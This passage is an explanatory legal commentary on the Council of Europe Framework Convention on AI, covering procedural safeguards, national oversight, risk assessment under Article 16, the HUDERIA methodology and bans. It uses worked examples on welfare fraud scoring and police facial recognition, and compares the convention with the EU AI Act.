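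The French text refers to decisions *fondées en grande partie* ("based in large part") on the use of the system, which sounds stricter than the English "substantially informed by". If an official gives a risk score a third of the weight in a decision, the score has arguably informed the decision substantially, but the decision is hardly based on it in large part. A Party that wanted a high threshold could cite the French text.

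Stoyanova objects that the significance threshold creates two tiers of harm, normal and significant. Human rights law generally requires a remedy for minor interferences too, even if serious ones call for stronger procedures. The objection is sound for the information duties, but Article 14(1) itself has no threshold, and Article 21 preserves any remedy that other law guarantees. Someone who suffers a minor violation therefore keeps her remedy and loses only the convention's help in proving her case, though that may be a serious loss if a public authority holds all the evidence.

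### Procedural safeguards (Article 15)

Article 15(1) requires each Party to ensure that people affected by an AI system that significantly impacts the enjoyment of human rights have effective procedural guarantees, "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law". Under paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report, this is a duty to keep existing guarantees available and effective. For example, if a claimant has a right to a hearing before a city stops her benefits, the city cannot drop the hearing because software now makes the decision.

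The Explanatory Report adds that the guarantees should include human oversight, such as human review before or after a decision. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in operational constraints that it cannot override, and should respond to its human operator. For example, a benefits system might be able to recommend stopping a payment but be technically unable to stop it until an official approves. The people who oversee the system also need competence, training and authority, because automation bias could otherwise turn their review into a formality.

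Article 15 itself does not mention human review. The first public draft of June 2022 contained a right to human review and a right of access to the relevant records, but according to Stoyanova both had been removed by July 2023. A person who wants human review must therefore rely on a commentary that is not authoritative, or on other law. Convention 108+, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views considered, but the word "solely" excludes many decisions that an official signs.

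Article 15(2) requires each Party to "seek to ensure" that, as appropriate for the context, people interacting with an AI system are told that they are not dealing with a human. The notice is meant to avoid manipulation and deception, and a chatbot on a government website would probably require one (paragraph 104). The Drafters make exceptions where a notice would defeat the purpose of using the system, as in some police work, and where the use of AI is obvious. The July 2023 draft was stronger because it gave people a right to know and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human.

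The main weakness of Article 15(2) is that it covers only direct interaction. Someone whose file passes through a back-office scoring system never interacts with it. Stoyanova points out that the convention imposes no clear duty to tell people that such a system is being used. The closest thing to one is in paragraph 58 of the Explanatory Report, where the Drafters say that transparency should include informing people about the level of automation in consequential decisions.

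### Example: a refused welfare benefit

Suppose a city in a country that is a Party to the convention uses an AI system, bought from a private firm, to score benefit applications from 0 to 100 for risk of fraud. A woman's application for housing benefit scores 91. A caseworker refuses it in a letter that mentions only "doubts about the information supplied". The convention covers this use, but in practice the applicant will usually depend on the national law that implements the Party's duties.

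Article 15(2) does not help her find out about the score, because she filled in a form and never interacted with the system. If national law requires the city to disclose the use of AI in its decisions, she learns about the score from the letter. If the Party considers disclosure inappropriate in fraud cases, she may never learn about it and could therefore be unable to pursue her claim.

**Passing the thresholds.** The Party would struggle to deny that the system could significantly affect human rights, because paragraph 18 of the Explanatory Report lists welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to violations. The Party might still try to exclude systems that merely "flag" applications for staff. The score must also have substantially informed the refusal, and it seems clear that it did if the caseworker had no other reason for doubt.

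She can now demand enough information to contest the refusal. A list of the factors the system considers, which paragraph 60 suggests, might show that it treats frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud. She could then explain that she moved three times because her landlords sold the homes she was renting. The city may object that disclosure would help fraudsters, and the firm may claim a trade secret. Paragraphs 62 and 99 recognise such interests, and a Party could give them a lot of weight. But an exception that left her unable to contest the refusal would be hard to reconcile with Article 14(2)(b). Telling her which factors raised her score, but not their exact weights, might be a reasonable compromise.

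**Human review.** She can ask for a person to reconsider the case. The city may reply that the caseworker already did so before signing the letter. That argument would be weak if the caseworker had no authority to disagree with the system, or if the office had never overruled a score above 90. However, a Party whose law contains no right to human review could argue that Article 15 does not add one.

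**Complaint and remedy.** The applicant can complain to a competent authority, which might be an administrative court or an equality body. To rely on Article 14(1), she must show a violation of a human right, for example that the system gives higher scores to people of foreign origin. The remedy must put the situation right, perhaps through a fresh decision without the score and payment of the money she missed. If the system simply confused her with another applicant, she may have to use an ordinary administrative appeal instead.

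The result changes if the score was only a minor factor. Suppose the caseworker refused the benefit because the applicant's income was above the legal limit, and would have done so whatever the score. The system did not substantially inform the decision, so the applicant cannot demand information under Article 14(2)(b), and Article 15(1) probably does not apply either. The city must still document the system, because that duty depends on how the system could affect people's rights. The applicant can also dispute the income figure under ordinary law. But only the city knows how much the score counted, and the convention does not require it to prove that the score was minor.

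Whether the information duty applies is less clear if the score only determines whom the city investigates. Inspectors visit the applicant because of her score of 91, find some undeclared income, and refuse the benefit on that ground. The score does not appear in the reasons for the decision, but without it nobody would have visited her. The Dutch agency that sent inspectors more often to students with a migration background used its risk scores in a similar way. A Party that defines "substantially informed" narrowly could exclude these cases from the information duty, although discriminatory selection could still violate human rights.

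If a bank had refused her a loan because of a similar score, her position would depend on the Party's private-sector declaration.

### National oversight bodies (Article 26)

Article 26 requires each Party to establish or designate at least one effective mechanism to oversee compliance with the convention. These mechanisms must act independently and impartially, and must have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A Party with more than one must help them co-operate where practicable. A Party may assign oversight to existing bodies, such as data protection authorities, or set up new ones (paragraph 141 of the Explanatory Report).

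Independence means "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant parts of government and parliament. The Drafters accept that an oversight body may be part of a government department that assesses or supervises AI systems (paragraph 142). This could work if the body has its own budget and nobody can dismiss its head for an unwelcome finding, but the standard is fairly relaxed. Stoyanova notes that the Drafters do not mention distance from private companies, which may influence the technical standards that regulators rely on.

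The negotiators weakened this article over successive drafts. According to Stoyanova, the first draft provided for national supervisory authorities and a procedure that could lead to a ban on a system. The next draft dropped the possibility of a ban. In July 2023 the negotiators replaced "authorities" with "mechanisms", and in December they removed the reference to supervision. The final text does not specify whether the bodies must be able to handle complaints, impose fines or go to court. Under Convention 108+, by contrast, supervisory authorities have the power to issue decisions on violations and take part in legal proceedings.

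Under Article 26(2), national supervisory bodies oversee compliance with the convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". A Party could take this to mean that its regulator may check whether a city, for example, followed national law, but not whether that law satisfies the convention.

### International follow-up (Articles 23, 24 and 29)

Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties on how it applies the convention to public authorities and addresses risks from private actors (Article 24). It must submit its first report within two years of becoming a Party and further reports periodically, but the convention does not set the interval between them. The convention also does not provide for independent experts to check the reports.

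The Conference consists of the Parties' own representatives. Under Article 23, it identifies problems, considers amendments, exchanges information and makes non-binding recommendations on interpretation. It may also hold public hearings. The Council of Europe says the Conference determines how far Parties are implementing the convention, but Article 23 does not expressly give it that task. Stoyanova thinks making recommendations arguably involves some oversight.

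The Explanatory Report and the convention differ on who can call a meeting of the Conference of the Parties. According to paragraph 131 of the report, the Conference can meet only at the request of the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties. Article 23(3) of the convention also lets the Council of Europe's Secretary General convene it "whenever necessary", and the treaty text prevails.

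The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. A single Party that maintains an objection could therefore hold up the rules, and with them the format of the reports. In a text on concluding the convention, reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU expects the Conference to play "a major role" and provides for the Council of the EU to set the EU's position on the rules. Under the same text, only the EU, and not its member states, should become a Party, so one report might have to cover public authorities in 27 countries.

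Until the Conference exists, a Council of Europe committee is looking after the convention. The committee that negotiated it finished its work in 2025. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies took over on 1 January 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*. The new committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies* (2025). Unless the fifth ratification comes by the end of August 2027, the mandate will expire before the convention enters into force, and the ministers will need to extend it or give the task to another body.

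If two Parties disagree about the convention, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including the Conference. They could agree to arbitration, but neither can force the other into it. The applicant in the welfare example has no role in this procedure, and another government is unlikely to pursue a dispute over her housing benefit.

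### Courts and the enforcement debate

The convention creates no court, and individuals cannot bring complaints under it to an international body. The European Court of Human Rights cannot find a breach of the AI convention, but it can hear a case about AI under the European Convention on Human Rights. If the welfare applicant lived in a Council of Europe member state and had exhausted the remedies there, she could complain to the Court about discrimination or a violation of her right to private life. A judgment in her favour would bind the state.

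The AI convention could help an applicant before the European Court of Human Rights. The Court regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, as Stoyanova explains, so it might treat Articles 14 and 15 of the AI convention as evidence of what fair procedure requires when officials use AI. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the Court had not yet ruled on harm from AI systems. The closest cases concerned mass surveillance and the Russian authorities' use of facial recognition.

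Critics see the lack of international enforcement as a serious weakness, in addition to the thresholds and the diluted oversight article. The Drafters answer in paragraphs 19, 94 and 95 of the Explanatory Report that each Party already has courts, regulators and human rights procedures, and that the convention requires it to apply them to AI.

There is good evidence that existing courts can do this work. Civil society groups challenged the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled, without needing an AI treaty, that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

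The answer is less convincing outside Europe. An applicant in Canada could complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose views are not legally binding, but an applicant in Japan or the United States could not, because neither country has accepted that procedure. Even in Europe, a court can help only if somebody brings a case, and few people will challenge a score they don't know about. A Party that wanted to rely on its existing courts for enforcement would first have to require public authorities to tell people when an AI system has scored them.

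## Risk and impact management, bans and moratoria

Article 16, which makes up the whole of Chapter V, requires each Party to look for risks before AI systems cause harm, whereas complaints and court cases usually begin afterwards. It also requires each Party to consider whether to permit some uses of AI at all.

### Managing risks (Article 16(1) to (3))

Article 16(1) of the Council of Europe convention requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 covers every system within the convention's scope, unlike the information duties in Article 14 and the safeguards in Article 15(1), which apply only to systems with significant effects. The measures for a low-risk system can be very light.

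Article 16(2) sets seven requirements for these measures. Suppose a public hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The Party's measures must:

1. take due account of the system's context and intended use, since ranking emergency patients calls for more care than scheduling routine eye tests
2. take due account of the severity and probability of potential impacts, such as a patient dying in the waiting room because of a rare mistake
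3. consider, where appropriate, the perspectives of stakeholders, especially people whose rights the system may affect, such as patients who speak little of the local language
4. apply repeatedly throughout the lifecycle, for example when the hospital extends the system to children
5. include monitoring for risks and adverse impacts, perhaps by comparing the system's rankings with what doctors later found
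6. include documentation of the risks, the actual and potential impacts, and the approach to managing them
7. require, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant modifications, such as a change of the underlying model

Paragraph 108 of the Explanatory Report adds duration and reversibility to severity and probability as factors in an assessment. An unnecessary hour in the waiting room is soon over, whereas a missed stroke can disable a patient for life. The same paragraph allows an assessment to consider the environment and the "projected benefits for society as a whole". Human rights law limits how far a government can use such benefits to justify grave harm to a few people for the sake of a small convenience to everybody else. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no balancing at all.

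The requirements on stakeholders and testing are the weakest of the seven, because both apply only "where appropriate". Under paragraph 109, testing "may include" giving independent auditors access to aspects of a system, and documentation may include public reporting of adverse impacts. A Party could therefore let a developer test its own product without outside auditors and publish nothing, though this would be harder to defend for the hospital's system than for a library's.

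Article 16(3) covers harm that has already happened. It requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures that "seek to ensure" that adverse impacts are adequately addressed. The impacts and the response "should" also be documented and inform risk management. If the hospital learned that its system ranked women with heart attacks too low, it would have to address the harm to the patients affected, and it should record the fault and test the next version for it.

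### Who carries out the assessment

A Party can organise risk and impact assessment in two ways, or combine them (paragraph 107). It can assess risk itself, by sorting uses of AI into legal categories such as low-risk and high-risk. It can also require the organisations that develop or use AI systems to assess each one. A law that combines the two might put all medical triage systems in a high-risk category and require every hospital to assess the system it buys.

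Legal categories take little effort to apply, and everyone knows in advance which rules they must follow, but the categories can miss a dangerous use that legislators did not foresee. Assessing each system can catch such a use, though the organisation carrying out the assessment often wants to approve the system. Paragraph 107 lets Parties limit operators' assessments to certain predefined categories and adjust the paperwork to the capacity of different private companies.

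According to paragraph 106, the purpose of Article 16 is "to ensure a uniform approach" to identifying and evaluating risks, but the Drafters also assume that the Parties are best placed to make the regulatory choices and should have some flexibility. The combination is awkward, but the two aims are compatible if "uniform" refers only to the steps. Every Party would then have to ask about severity, monitoring and so on, but could reach different answers.

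That is probably what the Drafters meant, but it provides fairly little uniformity. Two Parties could each meet all seven requirements and still have one rate a triage system "moderate" and the other rate the same system "very high", with no common scale for comparing the ratings. Paragraph 105 refers to developing "a methodology with concrete and objective criteria", which would help, but the convention does not contain one.

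### HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe has developed a method, HUDERIA, for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and more detailed resources in February 2026. Both public bodies and companies can use HUDERIA.

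HUDERIA has four elements, followed by regular review. It usually starts with a context-based risk analysis (COBRA). The project team describes the system and the people it may affect, then looks for risk factors in where the organisation will apply the system, how developers designed it, and how staff will use it. Next, the team maps potential impacts against a list of 17 areas of concern, such as privacy, education and the rule of law.

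COBRA ends with triage. The team can stop there if the system is unlikely to have any impact, if its impacts are insignificant, or if the team decides not to build or deploy it because the use is incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Only the more serious remaining cases go on to the full process. During triage, the team also considers some "zero questions", including whether existing technology or procedures would solve the problem better than AI. These are good questions to ask a hospital before it signs a contract.

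The second element is stakeholder engagement, which is optional. The team works out whom the system may affect, reflects on the limits of its perspective, and decides how to consult. The third is the risk and impact assessment, which examines how each harm could occur and how serious it would be. The fourth is a mitigation plan, which aims, in order of preference, to avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, or compensate them. For example, if a hospital's triage system overlooks heart attacks in women, the hospital should fix the system before it budgets for compensation.

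HUDERIA grades severity by three variables and considers probability separately:

| Variable | What the team asks |
|---|---|
| Scale | How serious is the harm, and who would suffer it most? |
| Scope | How many people does it affect, and for how long? |
| Reversibility | How far, and with how much effort, can they return to their earlier position? |
| Probability | How likely is the harm to occur? |

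The duration that the Drafters mention in paragraph 108 thus falls under scope.

HUDERIA does not prescribe a formula for combining the variables, and a careless one could rank harms wrongly. Suppose a team rates scale and scope from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. The wrongful imprisonment of one man scores 5 × 1 = 5, while a minor nuisance to a whole city scores 2 × 5 = 10, so the nuisance looks twice as bad. For human rights, HUDERIA suggests that a team consider grave harms to few people as well as slight harms to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it emphasizes widespread and lasting effects.

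HUDERIA is not legally binding, and the document states that it is neither an aid to interpreting the convention nor "a means for implementing" it. *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025), a Council of Europe publicity text, goes further and states that the method "supports the implementation" of the convention. The two descriptions are just about compatible. A Party may use HUDERIA in whole, in part or not at all, and following it does not prove compliance with Article 16. It can therefore provide the uniform approach of paragraph 106 only if Parties choose to adopt it.

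### Pilots and unfinished parts

The main practical test of HUDERIA so far took place in Ukraine in 2024 and 2025. Leslie and Klymchuk explain in *From Treaty to Practice* that the Ministry of Digital Transformation gave each participating company a mentor with legal expertise. The products included a video analytics platform, a tool that fills out doctors' reports and a fitness app that uses computer vision. Participants asked for basic training in human rights, more concrete examples of how to grade severity, and a way to check compliance with the EU's AI Act at the same time. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the expertise available in its AI sandbox.

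The requests are more informative than the article's enthusiasm. If companies with mentors found severity hard to grade, companies without them will probably find it harder. Leslie and Klymchuk are not independent evaluators, since Leslie has advised the Council of Europe's committee on HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister. They report no figures on harms that the pilot found or prevented, so the pilot shows that companies can complete the process with help but provides little evidence of whether it makes anybody safer.

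The Council of Europe has also trained people to use the method. About 90 participants attended the first HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg in June 2025, and 20 to 25 technical experts were due to discuss how practical the method was in the same week.

Several parts of HUDERIA were still unfinished in 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), in April the responsible committee asked for a revised draft of the guidance on stakeholder engagement. It also discussed guidance on procurement and on dividing responsibilities, postponed work on templates, and welcomed the idea of an online tool. The committee's mandate sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the guidance on engagement and responsibilities. The templates may matter most to small companies, which probably have no one on staff who can turn 17 areas of concern into a working document.

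### Bans and moratoria (Article 16(4))

Article 16(4) requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI "where it considers such uses incompatible" with respect for human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law. A moratorium is a temporary ban. The duty is to assess, and the Party decides whether a use is incompatible and what to do about it (paragraph 111).

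The duty to assess under Article 16(4) arises only once a Party considers a use incompatible, so a government that never raised the question would seem to have no such duty. It would still have to identify and assess risks under Article 16(1). If it did so honestly for an AI system that scores citizens' political loyalty, for example, the problem would be hard to miss.

A Party that concludes that a use of AI violates human rights has less freedom than Article 16(4) suggests, because Article 4 already obliges it to act. It could choose strict limits instead of a ban, but it could hardly complete its assessment and then do nothing.

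Under paragraph 112 of the Explanatory Report, a Party should consider a ban or moratorium only where it finds that a use poses an "unacceptable risk", and it may first examine whether other measures could mitigate that risk. The Party should also have a review procedure so that it can lift a ban once the risk has fallen enough, or extend it to new practices.

The first draft included a procedure for banning a system, which might have let a regulator stop one company's defective product, but the negotiators soon dropped it. Article 16(4) instead concerns types of use. It requires the Party to make a decision but does not specify which of its institutions should do so.

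The final text does not ban any use of AI by name, although the preamble opposes using AI for repressive purposes, including arbitrary surveillance and censorship. This will disappoint anyone who hoped the first binding treaty on AI would set some common limits. A government could ratify the convention and keep every AI system it already has if it judged them all compatible.

The Drafters' general answer, in paragraph 106, is that Parties know their own legal, political and social circumstances best. That works well for uses whose danger depends on the setting, but less well for a system that identifies peaceful critics so that the police can arrest them, since no local circumstances would make that acceptable. A better reply is that human rights law already forbids such conduct whatever technology the police use, and that Article 4 applies that law to AI. But a named prohibition would have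 been easier to enforce, because a critic of the government would need to show only that the system existed, not that its use was disproportionate.

### Public consultation and skills (Articles 19 and 20)

Article 19 requires each Party to "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive due consideration, as appropriate, through public discussion and consultation with a range of stakeholders. The Drafters note the importance of consultation when a Party discusses a ban (paragraph 112). Each Party chooses the topics, frequency and method, which could be a survey, a public hearing, an expert panel or a citizens' jury (paragraph 121). It does not have to follow the advice it receives. The Drafters suggest only that it could tell participants what it thought of their views.

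An online questionnaire and a citizens' jury would probably both satisfy Article 19, but the choice between them matters. A questionnaire about police cameras will mostly attract people who already have strong opinions, while a jury can hear from police officers, engineers and people whom a system has wrongly identified.

Article 20 requires Parties to encourage and promote digital literacy for the whole population, and expert skills for those who manage the risks of AI. According to paragraph 124, this second group includes judges, data protection authorities, equality bodies, and the providers and users of AI systems. Training could cover the limits of different models, how people misread their outputs, and the perspectives of communities that suffer disproportionate harm (paragraph 123). The Ukrainian companies' request for human rights training suggests that Article 16 will not work well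 without Article 20.

### How the EU's AI Act fits

The AI Act, which the EU relies on for private actors, combines the two approaches described in paragraph 107 of the Explanatory Report. The legislators sorted uses into categories, and operators must assess individual systems in the high-risk category.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, welfare, policing, migration and the courts. Under Article 9 of the Act, providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the lifecycle, much as Article 16(2) of the convention requires. Other rules cover documentation, testing and human oversight. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private users must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Far fewer duties apply to systems outside the category. Paragraph 107 of the explanatory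 report allows this, as long as the EU deals with the remaining risks by other means.

The convention leaves each Party to name prohibited practices, as Article 5 of the AI Act does. As adopted in 2024, the article bans social scoring that leads to people being treated badly without justification or in unrelated contexts, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work and in schools except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission must consider every year whether to amend the list, which is quite close to the review procedure in paragraph 112 of the Explanatory Report.

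The EU AI Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Most of its high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and policing. On that timetable, the convention could enter into force before the high-risk duties apply, if three more ratifications came quickly. Until they did apply, the EU would have to rely on other law, such as the impact assessments that the General Data Protection Regulation requires for risky uses of personal data.

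### Example: live facial recognition by the police

Suppose the police in a large city want to install cameras at the main railway station. Software would compare every passing face with a watchlist of 500 people wanted for crimes and alert officers to a match within seconds. This is ordinary police work, so the national security exemption does not apply.

The risk assessment covers the context, which is a place that many people cannot avoid, and the intended use, which is to find suspects. HUDERIA's resources link this kind of police work, including identification and surveillance, to 11 of the 17 areas of concern, among them privacy, equality and peaceful assembly.

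The probability of harm depends on the number of people scanned as well as the error rate. Suppose police use facial recognition at a station that 100,000 people pass through each day, and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000. It would produce ten false alerts a day. If two people on the watchlist also pass through and the software recognises both, ten of the day's twelve alerts would be wrong. Even with a low error rate, then, most of the people officers stop could be innocent. The severity of the harm might range from a two-minute identity check to an armed arrest in front of the person's children. Immediately deleting all faces that do not match would shorten the intrusion but would not undo the scanning.

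The police should then hear from the people affected, including passengers, victims of crime, and members of ethnic groups for whom the software may be less accurate. Before the launch, they should test the system in the station's own lighting, on a realistic range of faces, and perhaps let an independent auditor see the results. Afterwards, they would count false alerts and record who was stopped. They would reassess the risks if a supplier updated the software or a commander wanted to move the cameras to a political demonstration, where people may stay away for fear of being identified. If the system leads to a wrongful arrest, Article 16(3) calls for an adequate response, which might include compensation and a higher threshold for alerts.

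Suppose that two Parties outside the EU receive identical assessments of live facial recognition by the police. Party A concludes that scanning everyone in a public place to find a few suspects is incompatible with the right to private life, whatever the error rate, and bans the police from using the technology. Party B reaches that conclusion only about demonstrations. It bans live facial recognition there but allows it at stations to find suspects in serious crimes, if a judge approves each watchlist and two officers check each match. Its law expires after three years unless parliament renews it.

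Both decisions are consistent with Article 16(4), because each Party judged incompatibility for itself and chose a measure to match. A moratorium would suit a third country concerned only about accuracy, because the country could lift it when the software improved. It would make little sense for Party A, which objects to the scanning itself.

Party B's other human rights obligations limit its freedom. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's right to private life by using facial recognition to identify and arrest him. If Party B is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, it could not lawfully lift its ban for demonstrations and then treat protesters the same way. A Party would also breach Article 16 of the Framework Convention if it installed the cameras without assessing the risks.

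The AI Act's position falls between those of the two Parties. It prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but lets member states authorise it for a few purposes, such as finding abducted children, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use normally needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Member states may also adopt stricter rules, so a use that is lawful in one EU country could be illegal in another.
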